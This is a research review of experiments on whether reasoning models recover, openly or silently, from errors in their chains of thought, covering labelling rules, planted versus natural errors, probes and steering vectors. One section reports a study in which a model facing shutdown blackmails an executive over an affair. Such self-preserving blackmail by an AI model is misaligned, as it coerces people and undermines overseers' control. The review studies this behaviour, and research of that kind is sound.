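Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They tested R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, four of which von Recum and colleagues also tested, on maths, science and programming questions. Instead of editing a model's own trace, they started its reasoning with one of four kinds of text:

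- An uninformative thought contains only filler, such as "I know the answer to this."
- An irrelevant thought answers a completely different question.
- A misdirecting thought answers a slightly altered version of the question.
- An incorrect thought tries to answer the right question but gets it wrong.

Most models easily recognised filler and irrelevant thoughts when asked about them. Yet accuracy dropped when the models' own reasoning began with the same texts, in the worst case by 92% of its original value. The models were poor at both recognising incorrect thoughts and recovering from them. The gap between recognising a bad thought and recovering from it is therefore clearest for text unrelated to the question.

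Larger models were better at recognising irrelevant thoughts but worse at recovering from short ones. When the reasoning began with only the first 10% of an irrelevant thought, the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. The pattern also appeared in two other model families, including EXAONE-Deep, whose 32B version handled a change of topic poorly in von Recum and colleagues' test.

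The second experiment made recovery harder in several ways. Von Recum and colleagues altered one step and, in most conditions, kept the correct reasoning before it, so the model had sound reasoning to return to. Yang and colleagues gave the model no sound reasoning, and their full-length thoughts could be complete solutions with final answers. They also did not restrict the test to problems that every model could solve. For incorrect thoughts, they used only questions that a 1.5B model had got wrong at least once in five attempts, which favours harder questions.

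EXAONE-Deep-32B's results suggest that sound reasoning before a disruption helps a model recover. The model got 48.7% of its maths continuations right when the topic changed after 10% of its own trace, and 80.4% when it changed after 90%. Part of that increase would have happened anyway because less of the problem remained, but the model was almost always right after a correct step at either position.

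Models also recover poorly from their own bad starts. *SteadyThought* (2026) collected cases in which the model's first line of reasoning was wrong and had the model continue from there. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached the right answer in only 13.2% of cases, and Qwen3-8B in 23.5%. The same 1.5B model was right at least 81.6% of the time after a planted wrong step in a maths problem. The problems a model starts badly are probably harder for it, so comparing 13.2% with 81.6% doesn't isolate the effect of the error.

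*Re²* (2026) used a better comparison, between models' accuracy when continuing from the first part of a wrong solution and their accuracy when solving the same problem from scratch. For most wrong solutions, keeping the first 20% significantly lowered accuracy, and keeping more lowered it further. The case studies in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describe later reasoning that tends to justify an early mistake instead of revising it, which may be one reason for the drop.

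### Do doubt words cause recovery?

Doubt often appears in failed traces too. Yang and colleagues read 30 traces in which the 70B model failed after a short irrelevant thought, and 29 contained self-questioning. The model checked details of its reasoning about the wrong question without recognising the mix-up. In 30 successes, it recognised the mix-up in its reasoning trace 16 times, returned to the right question only in the response after the trace nine times, and was right by chance five times.

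Larger samples show a similar difference between doubting and correcting. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label 15,282 traces by 15 models, some of which also process images. Text-only models were right 13.9 percentage points less often when the trace expressed uncertainty, and 12.4 points more often when it corrected a step. Hard questions could explain the first result, since they cause both doubt and mistakes, so Nyandwi and colleagues also compared eight traces by Qwen3-4B for each of 250 maths questions. On the same question, the reasoning version was about equally accurate whether or not it expressed doubt (a difference of 0.6 points), but traces with a correction were right 26.7 points more often. GPT-4o had the right answers when it labelled the traces, which may have made it more likely to label something as a correction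 when the final answer was right.

To test whether expressing doubt causes recovery, von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" directly after each edit on the logic problems. Averaged over the models, this raised majority robustness by about one point or less after a wrong step or an invented fact, by 20.5 points after an early change of topic, and by 3.0 points after an early paraphrase. The models already recovered from most wrong steps, so there was little room for improvement there. The small gain after a paraphrase suggests that a lack of doubt may not be the main reason paraphrasing does harm.

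Models have more room to improve on natural errors. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, took Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at problems from a 2026 maths competition, cut each attempt at ten points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. Adding "wait" or "hmm" had about as little effect as adding "turtle" or "banana". The same words worked much better when the researchers ended the model's message and sent them as a new user message.

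Some of that improvement may come from the limit on length. In the full method, Jeon and colleagues used the message "Resolve this concisely", and the model with the largest gains had often reached that limit before answering. A "wait" that prolongs the reasoning can't solve that problem. Still, the result suggests that the difference in message format between GPT-4 and Claude in Yee and colleagues' experiments may have affected how often each model recovered, as well as how openly.

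Doubt words such as "Wait" have a larger effect on models that seldom check themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gave 14 non-reasoning models the same errors, placed either in the user's text or in the model's own. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own text that they could correct in the user's. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding "Wait" reduced this failure rate by 89.3%.

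Yang and colleagues also found that adding "But wait, let me think again" after a bad opening raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the opening was an incorrect thought or a full-length misdirecting one. Accuracy was still at most about half of what the models achieved without the bad opening. A general instruction to look out for mistakes changed accuracy by no more than five points in either direction.

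*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that suppressing "Wait" and "Hmm" shortened reasoning traces without a general loss of accuracy. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found an average of 106 such words per response in a reasoning model, and penalising them hardly changed its accuracy on a set of maths problems. Many of them must therefore be unnecessary. *Oops, Wait* (2026) suggests one reason. A "wait" may come before the model becomes much more confident of its answer, when it is still revising, or afterwards, when it is only checking.

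The word "wait" may also express a decision that the model has already made internally. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, identified features in a model's activations just before "wait" that made the word more or less likely. Changing some of these features also changed what the model did next, such as starting again or double-checking. If the same internal state leads to both the word and the check, the two will usually occur together, but removing the word would not necessarily prevent the check.

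A doubt word can trigger a check in a model that would otherwise have carried on, but it adds little when the model would have checked anyway. It also isn't necessary for recovery, since the DeepSeek-R1 models in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* often recovered silently.

### Finding the first wrong step

A model can recover from an error without saying where it is, but it usually has to locate the error to correct it explicitly. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a test in which a model reads a finished trace and must identify the first wrong step. Models of that time struggled to find the mistakes, but their answers improved when they were told where the mistakes were.

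Von Recum and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. The table gives the percentage of traces for which each model gave the right location.

| Task | GPT-4 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | QwQ-32B | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 78.3 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 86.8 | 94.6 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 25.0 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
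| Matching brackets | 17.1 | 35.8 | 66.7 | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 29.2 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 64.3 |

Word sorting remained difficult even for OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. R1-Distill-Llama-70B was worse than GPT-4 at word sorting and logical deduction, so training on reasoning traces does not improve error detection on every task.

GPT-4 also differs from the reasoning models in age, size and training data, and it received worked examples while they did not. Two versions of Qwen3-30B, one trained to reason and one not, make a closer comparison. They scored 76.4% and 76.0% on arithmetic, which suggests that reasoning training explains little of the improvement on that task. On word sorting, however, the reasoning version scored 50.8% and the other 2.8%.

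The first wrong step can be hard to find because it may look harmless. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a trace may become visibly inconsistent only several steps after the original mistake. A model that checks one step at a time may then flag the wrong step. A model trying to recover could similarly correct a contradiction but leave its cause in place.

### Models released in 2026

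Researchers can't make the leading closed models continue from an edited trace, so the most recent tests of this kind use open-weight models. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B. They edited half of the traces, warned the models that a trace might have been edited, and asked whether it had been. In most conditions the models did only slightly better than chance, even when the second half of the trace was missing. In early trials without a warning, the models did no better than chance.

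Most of these edits, such as good paraphrases, were not errors that a model needed to notice, so the results for inserted text are more relevant to recovery. When Napa and colleagues told the models that a trace contained one irrelevant extra step, the models identified it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. But when the extra step was relevant to the problem and only failed to follow from the previous step, the models' accuracy at detecting that the trace had changed fell well below chance. Models may therefore overlook a planted step that fits the surrounding text, as a changed number in a calculation often does.

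*SecondChance* (2026) tested how well AI agents, which complete tasks through a series of actions, recover after something goes wrong during longer tasks. GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 calls to the model for each complete recovery, including calls made in failed attempts, and Gemma-4-31B needed 27. The older Llama-3.3-70B needed 415 because most of its attempts failed. On one set of tasks, agents corrected the error in 84 runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them.

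Recent models also differ in how often they revise their reasoning in the text. *AhaPro* (2026) counted useful revisions in traces for picture puzzles, such as reinterpreting a clue or dropping an answer that conflicted with the evidence. Anthropic's Opus made about 16 per 10,000 characters, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash made about 2.5. Gemini's traces were almost five times as long but contained fewer useful revisions in total, so the length of a trace is a poor guide to how much correction it contains.

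## How far do results depend on how errors are planted and recoveries labelled?

The share of recoveries that count as silent depends so heavily on the labelling rule that figures from different papers can't be compared directly. Error propagation is easier to measure, because it depends mainly on whether the final answer is right. Results also depend on how experimenters plant errors. Natural errors also tend to occur in harder problems than planted ones, which would lower their recovery rate even if models handled both the same way.

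### Four sets of instructions for the same judge

Jia and Mu first labelled Gemma's continuations with a keyword rule that counted words such as "wait" or "actually" as self-correction, the original value as silent bypass, and a wrong answer as propagation. The rule made systematic mistakes. For example, some planted errors contained correction words, which it counted as corrections by the model. Jia and Mu therefore had a language model, Claude Haiku, judge the cases that the rule could not settle. This raised the silent share on GSM8K from 41% to 94.5% and lowered the propagation rate across all three question sets from 43.0% to 27.8%.

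They then had the judge relabel the 15,336 continuations that did not count as propagation, using four versions of its instructions. The silent share was 4.0% with one version and 89.2% with another, "strict correction", which told the judge to count a self-correction only if the text shows that the model engaged with the planted claim. With the original instructions, about 63% of recoveries were silent.

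The propagation count was the same for all four versions only because Jia and Mu did not have the judge relabel those cases. The earlier drop from 43.0% to 27.8% shows that this count can also change with the method.

### One continuation, several labels

In one of Jia and Mu's examples, Gemma had to evaluate the logical expression "not(True) and False". The planted step wrongly gave the value of not(True) as True. Gemma continued with "not(True) and False = False and False = False" and answered False. It used the right value of not(True) and did not mention the error.

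| Labelling rule | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Mu's original instructions | Self-correction | The model calculated with the right value |
| Jia and Mu's "strict correction" instructions | Silent bypass | The model did not respond to the false claim |
| Yee and colleagues' main text | Unfaithful | No text identifies the error |
| Yee and colleagues' appendix | Faithful | The model redid the calculation correctly |

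The label in the first row comes from the "implicit correction" clause in the judge's instructions. Yet Jia and Mu report no self-corrections among 552 continuations on this type of task. Either the judge did not apply the clause there, or the keyword rule had already labelled those cases.

This continuation is arguably not a recovery at all. If Gemma had used the planted claim, it would have calculated "True and False", which is also False. The error could not have changed the answer, so the manual check by Yee and colleagues would have removed this example. Counting harmless errors like this one makes recovery look more common than it is, especially silent recovery, because the model doesn't need to address them to answer correctly.

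The rules also conflict in simpler cases. In Jia and Mu's apple problem, the planted numbers lead to 12 instead of 8, but the model continues, "So she has 8 apples total." This is a real recovery, which Jia and Mu call silent bypass. Yee and colleagues would have called it faithful, because the model states the right value straight after the error.

### What human annotators decided

Two people independently labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations without seeing the existing labels. Jia and Mu deliberately included many cases on which the four versions of the instructions disagreed. The annotators gave the same label 97.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects this figure for chance:

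κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both people labelled at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa was 0.93, which implies that p_e was about 64%.

The annotators' labels matched Jia and Mu's original ones only 76.0% of the time. Of the 119 continuations originally labelled as self-correction, the annotators labelled 86 as silent. They labelled only 13 originally silent continuations as self-correction. The "strict correction" instructions matched the annotators best, at 84%, compared with 63% for the original instructions and 49% and 20% for the other two. Gemma therefore probably recovered silently more often than the original labels show.

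A high kappa shows that two trained people can apply a written rule consistently, but not that the rule is right. Two people trained on Yee and colleagues' appendix might agree just as closely and still call the apple example faithful.

The judge also made more mistakes on some tasks and error types than on others. The original labels matched the annotators' in 98.6% of cases on GSM8K, 71.7% on MMLU and 61.6% on BIG-Bench Hard. Among the five kinds of text error, contradicting a fact had the highest self-correction rate in the original labels, at 35.3%, but the annotators labelled all 31 sampled self-corrections of this kind as silent. Comparing silent shares can therefore mislead even within one paper, if the judge makes more mistakes in one condition than in another. Jia and Mu also report that the DeepSeek model corrected itself more often than Gemma, but the annotators checked only Gemma's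 continuations.

Some of these disagreements came from the planted text. In many of the disputed cases, the planted step named either an answer option that did not exist or the correct one, and the model continued without comment. When the step named the correct option, the model may have had no error to correct.

The annotators always agreed with each other on whether a continuation was propagation, and they agreed with the original labels 96.2% of the time. The disagreements with the original labels were all on BIG-Bench Hard, where a script had misread some right answers, often by picking up a stray letter "A". In a random sample of 25 continuations from that set, the propagation rate was 44% by the original labels and 24% by the annotators' labels.

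### Which figures can be compared

Propagation and total recovery are the safest measures to compare between papers, provided every planted error would have changed the answer. *Self-Correction Bench* uses only this kind of measure. Its judge decides whether the final answer is right, and three judges from different companies all agreed on 95.0% of a sample of 238 answers. But such a score cannot separate silent recoveries from explicit ones.

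To compare silent recovery as well, researchers could record simpler facts about each continuation, such as whether the text mentions an error, restates the right value or redoes the calculation. Anyone could then apply their own definition to the same data. Yee and colleagues' five categories would come close to this if they reported each one separately in their tables.

### Text that the model would not have written

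In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether edits have a different effect when they come from the model itself. Most of their experiments used a fictional scenario in which a reasoning model reads a company's emails and learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. In some traces, the model decides to blackmail the executive.

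The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from the same model's other traces or from other models' traces. For the rest, they stopped the trace at the chosen point, had the model write many next sentences, and kept those with the intended meaning. These sentences are "on-policy", meaning the model could plausibly have written them at that point.

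The handwritten and borrowed sentences changed the blackmail rate very little on average. The sampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The researchers also classified the text right after each insertion, in this scenario and on competition maths problems. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model ignored the sentence, or acknowledged it but kept its plan. In the rest, it changed its plan.

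| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: acknowledged only | Maths: ignored | Maths: acknowledged only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 9.2% | 26.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 24.2% | 25.9% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 10.3% | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Sampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 32.3% | 12.6% |

Macar and colleagues conclude that artificial edits can distort measurements because they look out of place and may trigger error correction. If so, experiments with planted errors overestimate how well models recover from their own mistakes. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored foreign sentences more than twice as often as sentences sampled from the model itself.

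The maths results are more relevant to recovery experiments, and they show a different pattern. The model ignored handwritten sentences least often and sampled ones most often. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge a sentence without changing its plan when the sentence was foreign. The model might therefore comment more on a planted error in a maths problem than on a natural one, which would make explicit recovery look more common. This evidence is only suggestive, because the inserted sentences were doubts and questions, not wrong calculations.

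The sampled sentences may also have worked better because they were more relevant. One of them, "However, that's speculative," responds to the plan the model had just suggested, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear almost anywhere. Macar and colleagues also gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it write sentences, but these were still less effective than the sampled ones. So the difference doesn't seem to depend only on how unlikely the individual words were.

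A planted error is "foreign" only in the sense that the model was unlikely to write it. A language model has no separate record of who wrote a trace. Whether the model writes "60 / 4 = 16 sets" or an experimenter plants it in the same place, the input is the same, so each continuation is equally likely in both cases. But a model that can divide 60 by 4 would almost always write 15, so a planted 16 conflicts with its prediction. Natural errors are more often ones to which the model gave a fairly high probability.

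An experimenter could use Macar and colleagues' method to test how much this matters, by having the model write the same step many times, with some randomness, and collecting the wrong values it produces. If the model recovers from these values less often than from random changes of the same size, random changes make recovery look too easy.

### The same error in a different message

The position of an error in the conversation can matter more than its content. In an example from *Self-Correction Bench*, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3. When the answer was in the model's own message, the model stopped without correcting it. When the same words were in the user's message, the model replied that this was wrong and gave the answer 2. The paper calls the difference a blind spot and calculates it as

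blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's message) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0% means that the error's position makes no difference, and 100% means that the model corrects only the user's errors. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both below the 64.5% average for the paper's 14 non-reasoning models.

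Reasoning models generally had a small blind spot or none, but the result depended on the type of error. On very simple questions, R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave the right answer 90.6% of the time when the error was in the user's message, but only 46.2% of the time when it was in its own, a blind spot of 49% in relative terms. On harder maths problems with real errors from model-written solutions, the figures were 49.1% and 48.9%, so the blind spot almost disappeared.

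These comparisons change two things at once, because an error in the user's message is someone else's and the model responds to it at the start of a new message. The experiment can't separate these effects, as the paper acknowledges. The same problem affects Yee and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with Claude.

### Recovery from natural errors

Yee and colleagues compared their planted errors with mistakes GPT-4 made on its own. They examined 200 faulty traces, 50 from each problem set, and removed those where the question was unclear or the answer was right in substance. Of the 74 that remained, seven contained a calculation error that GPT-4 carried through. In another six, GPT-4 tried to skip intermediate steps, which the researchers considered similar to unfaithful recovery.

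They regard this as preliminary evidence that their planted errors and the resulting behaviour also occur naturally. But only about one in ten of the natural failures involved the kind of calculation error they had planted. All 74 traces ended in a wrong answer, so none shows a recovery.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked only at traces that ended in a right answer, and found silent corrections in at most about 2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked whether each step was correct, marked mistakes that a later step had silently fixed, and then re-examined each of those cases separately. The researchers call these rates a lower bound because Claude probably missed some cases. They found no silent corrections in early experiments with programming problems that the models could not have seen in training.

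These low percentages are shares of all correct answers, most of which probably contained no mistake, so they do not show that models rarely recover silently after making one. Suppose 4 in every 100 correct traces contain a wrong step, and the model fixes two silently and two openly. Arcuschin and colleagues' measure would be 2%, even though half of the recoveries were silent.

Yee and colleagues' sample left out all recoveries, and Arcuschin and colleagues' sample left out all errors that led to a wrong answer, so neither study can give a natural recovery rate. To calculate that rate, researchers would need to find every trace with a wrong step that matters, whether or not its final answer is correct.

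*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) included traces with both right and wrong answers. Ten models answered questions about supplied texts, and human annotators checked 2,044 steps in 437 of the traces. Of the traces with at least one "unfaithful" step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. At first sight, this suggests models recover from about half of their own mistakes.

But Pham and colleagues call a step unfaithful if the supplied text does not support it. A true fact the model learned in training can therefore count as unfaithful, although nothing needs correcting. An unfaithful step may also have no effect on the answer. Some questions were multiple-choice, so a model could guess correctly. The researchers also chose traces on which three language-model judges had disagreed, to make the test difficult. The 49.5% is therefore not an estimate of how often models recover in ordinary use.

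### Finding natural errors is itself unreliable

Experimenters know where a planted error is, but someone has to find a natural one. Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, show how much that search can affect the results. They had GPT-5.2 look for mistakes in the reasoning that small models wrote before translating English sentences. GPT-5.2 judged each trace five times, and the researchers kept a mistake if at least three judgments included it.

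In one trace, Qwen3-8B had to translate a chick's "down" into Spanish. It chose *plumilla* (a pen nib) instead of *plumón* (soft feathers) and used that word in its translation.

Bilingual annotators then checked the mistakes that the judge had found in 30 of Qwen3-8B's translations into each of two languages.

| | Urdu | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes found by the judge | 189 | 58 |
| Confirmed by most annotators | 93.1% | 50.0% |
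| Confirmed or borderline mistakes that reached the translation | 41.1% | 84.0% |
| Translations without a major error | 0% | 80.0% |

The human check confirmed almost all the Urdu mistakes the judge flagged, but only half of the Spanish ones. Without that check, Qwen3-8B would appear to make about three times as many mistakes in this sample when translating into Urdu as into Spanish. When only confirmed mistakes are counted, it made about six times as many.

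More than half of the mistakes in the Urdu reasoning did not appear in the translation. This doesn't show that the model recovered, because a translation can avoid the mistake in the reasoning and still be wrong in another way. Most annotators found a major error in 28 of the 30 Urdu translations, and they split evenly on the other two. Bao and Carpuat also discarded mistakes that the model fixed later in the trace, which removed many of the cases that a study of recovery would need.

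### Why natural errors are harder to recover from

Experimenters usually plant errors in traces that led to the right answer, so they test only problems that the model can solve. Jia and Mu applied this filter and kept 86% of the GSM8K questions but only 58% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions. Natural errors are most common in the problems that such experiments leave out.

This difference in selection can produce a large gap in recovery rates even if the recovery mechanism is the same. The figures below are invented for illustration. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard problems. It has a 90% chance of recovering from any error in an easy problem and a 20% chance in a hard one, whether the error is natural or planted.

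| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with a natural error | 10 | 300 | 310 |
| Recoveries from natural errors | 9 | 60 | 69 (22%) |
| Error-free traces, with one error planted in each | 990 | 700 | 1,690 |
| Recoveries from planted errors | 891 | 140 | 1,031 (61%) |

The model recovers from 61% of planted errors but only 22% of natural ones, because nearly all of its natural errors are in hard problems. In general, if rᵢ is the chance of recovering from a particular error in a particular trace, and wᵢ is the share of the sample that consists of such cases, then

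recovery rate = Σ wᵢ rᵢ

Planting errors changes the shares wᵢ. It does not have to change any of the chances rᵢ.

Jia and Mu's results make this explanation plausible, because Gemma propagated more errors on harder tasks even among questions it could solve. *Self-Correction Bench* provides more direct evidence. When mistakes that models had left uncorrected in their own text were moved to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models knew enough to catch those mistakes, but they may not have known enough to correct many of the others, wherever they appeared.

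Selection could also change how often recoveries are silent. If a model recovers silently mainly when it can easily look up or recalculate the right value, silent recovery should be more common in the easier problems that experimenters use. In that case, finding that natural recoveries are less often silent would not show that models handle natural errors by a different mechanism.

A fairer comparison would use problems that the model solves about half the time. For each problem, researchers could collect the model's natural errors, plant similar errors at similar points in its correct traces, and label all the continuations without knowing which errors were planted. The model might still recover less often from its natural errors. For example, a model that has misunderstood the question may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its work, whereas an experimenter who changes a number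 leaves the rest of the reasoning sound.

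## What happens inside a model when it recovers silently?

The text of a silent recovery can't show whether the model registered the error, so researchers have looked for evidence in its activations. Small classifiers called probes can often predict from activations that a trace will end in a wrong answer, even when the model's output expresses confidence. Researchers disagree about whether the signal these probes detect also helps a model recover. Adding a vector derived from silent recoveries to reasoning models' activations made them recover from more planted errors, but similar interventions had little effect on models without reasoning training.

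### A wrong conclusion followed by a right answer

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, by Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, makes the strongest claim for a hidden correction mechanism. A reasoning model first writes a thinking section and then a final answer. For each question in GSM8K and MATH500 (a set of competition problems), GPT-5 wrote an opening for the thinking section that contained one arithmetic mistake and ended right after it. The reasoning model continued from there and then answered. A small model checked both the conclusion of the thinking and the final answer against the correct result.

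In the main example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted opening adds 3 and 4 to get 6. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B continued with 16 − 6 = 10 eggs and concluded that Janet makes $20. In its final answer, it wrote that she uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs, sells 9 and makes $18, but it did not mention the $20.

The three R1-Distill models recovered silently from between 55% and 78% of the GSM8K errors and between 41% and 59% of the MATH500 errors. On GSM8K, they corrected the error openly while thinking in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B corrected errors openly much more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH500. It recovered silently from 20.1% of the GSM8K errors.

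In at most 1.9% of unedited runs, a model reached a wrong conclusion and then gave the right answer. Phan and colleagues infer that the models do not use this ability on their own reasoning, but the figure is low partly because the models seldom reached a wrong conclusion. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did so in 17.5% of its GSM8K runs, and its final answer was right in about one in nine of those. That is far below its 55% rate for planted errors, but natural errors tend to occur in harder problems.

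### Does the model simply solve the problem again?

A model could produce this pattern by remembering the answer, or by ignoring the faulty thinking and solving the problem from scratch. Phan and colleagues ran several controls. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K cases in which a wrong conclusion came before a right answer.

| Condition | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen3-4B |
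|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 55.1 | 77.4 | 74.0 | 20.1 |
| New problems with different numbers and names | 68.5 | 71.2 | 71.6 | 48.7 |
| Thinking ends straight after the error | 67.3 | 77.6 | 80.1 | 80.5 |
| Question hidden | 41.4 | 62.0 | 66.8 | 12.1 |
| Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | 31.6 | 55.3 | 62.6 | 12.2 |

The models probably did not recover by recalling memorised answers. GPT-5 changed the numbers and the story in each question, so the models could not have seen the answers. They still recovered about as often as before, or more often.

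The other controls do not rule out the possibility that the model solved the problem again. When the researchers hid the question, the faulty thinking still contained most of it: 16 eggs, 3 for breakfast, 4 for muffins and $2 each. In the printed example, the model used the thinking only as a source of these numbers, which it then added correctly. Making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" did not force the model to rely on its earlier conclusion either. In the example, it wrote the phrase and then redid the sum. The instruction did cut silent recovery by R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 55% to 32%, so the model seems to have some flexibility in whether it follows its thinking or starts again.

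The best evidence that the model solves the problem afresh comes from ending its thinking straight after the error. The model then had only the question and one wrong sum, with no further reasoning, yet it usually answered correctly. Qwen3-4B recovered from 80.5% of the errors when the researchers cut its thinking short, compared with about 63%, openly or silently, with its full thinking section, so continuing to think after the error evidently did it more harm than good.

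The final answers in the duck problem also suggest that the model routinely redoes the calculation. The answer opens with the same sentence and goes through the same four steps whether the thinking before it was sound or faulty. Many of these recoveries may therefore need no hidden correction, because the model writes out the right calculation in its answer. The activations could still explain why it does not adopt the faulty conclusion it has just reached.

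A more direct test would require the model to give only a number as soon as its thinking ends. The model then could not redo the calculation in writing, so any recovery would have to come from internal computation.

### The critique vector

To look for such an internal process, Phan and colleagues compared two runs on each of 1,000 GSM8K training questions. In the ordinary run, the model reasoned correctly. In the recovered run, it reasoned from a planted error to a wrong conclusion. Both runs ended in a right answer. The researchers averaged the activations in each layer over the tokens of the final answer, and defined the critique vector as

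v = (1/N) Σ [h_recovered(q) − h_ordinary(q)]

where h is the average activation for question q, and the sum runs over all N questions. The vector points from a typical ordinary answer towards a typical answer after a silent recovery.

A probe distinguished the two kinds of run almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on both question sets. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random run of one kind higher than a random run of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

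This is weak evidence for a correction mechanism, because the text of the two runs also differs. The recovered run contains an opening by another model, a wrong sum, a wrong conclusion and an answer that contradicts that conclusion. The activations at each answer token depend on all the earlier text, so the probe could use any of these differences. Jia and Mu had a similar problem with their probes. When they used labels from their keyword rule, a probe identified the type of continuation with 99.9% accuracy, because the labels closely followed the kind of error they had planted. With the same activations but the judge's labels, accuracy fell to 75.0%.

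Phan and colleagues recognised the objection and tested their probe on runs that contained a planted error and ended in a wrong answer. It classified 64% to 68% of these as recoveries, compared with more than 98% of the real recoveries. They note that the lower figures are close to the 50% expected from a random classifier. But a probe that detected recovery should have classified almost none of these failures as recoveries, so it is probably responding largely to the faulty thinking itself.

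A new probe, trained to separate recovered runs from unrecovered ones, reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86 to 0.96 on MATH500. This comparison is fairer because every run contains a planted error. However, the activations still come from the final answer, where the model has written a correct calculation in the recovered runs and a wrong one in the others. The probe may be detecting the outcome of the recovery rather than its cause.

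Phan and colleagues multiplied the vector by the matrix that a model uses to turn activations into token scores, a method called the logit lens. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the highest-scoring tokens included "Wait", "however" and a Chinese phrase meaning "but actually". For Qwen3-4B, they included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually". The models may therefore represent a contrast that they do not express in their text. However, an answer that contradicts the preceding text could produce such a contrast regardless of how the model arrived at that answer.

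### Adding and subtracting the vector

Steering tests whether the vector affects behaviour. Phan and colleagues added αv to the activations in one layer while the model wrote, with α = 1 to strengthen the presumed signal and α = −1 to weaken it. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K questions with planted errors was normally 77%. Adding the vector raised it to nearly 90%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to just over 50%. The R1-Distill models' accuracy changed in the same directions.

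The drop is weaker evidence than the rise, because almost any disturbance can make a model less accurate, while an increase is harder to produce by accident. As a further check, Phan and colleagues steered with the model's input vector for the token "wrong". The effects were small and did not consistently follow the sign of α.

Adding the critique vector also made models slightly better at finding mistakes in finished solutions. Accuracy rose by about 2 points on ProcessBench, where the model has to find the first error in a maths solution, and by 1 to 7 points on BIG-Bench Mistake. Subtracting a vector derived from MATH500 had a larger effect, lowering the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 20 points on two harder parts of ProcessBench. Adding that vector raised accuracy on those parts by at most 5 points.

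The size of these effects is uncertain because the models' accuracy without steering varied widely between tests in the same paper. Qwen3-4B got 96% of unedited GSM8K questions right in the first analysis but only 57.7% in the steering experiment. The two tests used different sampling settings, but those alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. If another problem, such as unfinished or badly formatted responses, also lowered the score, steering might have raised it partly by reducing that problem.

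### A signal that predicts wrong answers without preventing them

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied natural errors and reached the opposite conclusion about causation. They had models solve MATH500 problems and trained a probe on the activations at the last token of each complete trace to predict whether the answer was wrong. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 on 200 held-out problems for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.72 to 0.85 for the four other models tested on held-out problems, including 0.85 for an R1-Distill model.

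The models' own confidence ratings were far less informative, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. As a predictor for Qwen2.5-3B, these ratings had an AUROC of only 0.67.

A probe on the first step alone reached 0.79, while a classifier using the words of that step reached 0.59. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as the model detecting an error and concealing it. But the text classifier only counted words, so it could not check whether a calculation was right. The first-step probe may also have detected that the problem was hard rather than a specific mistake, since it could predict failure before any error had appeared in the text.

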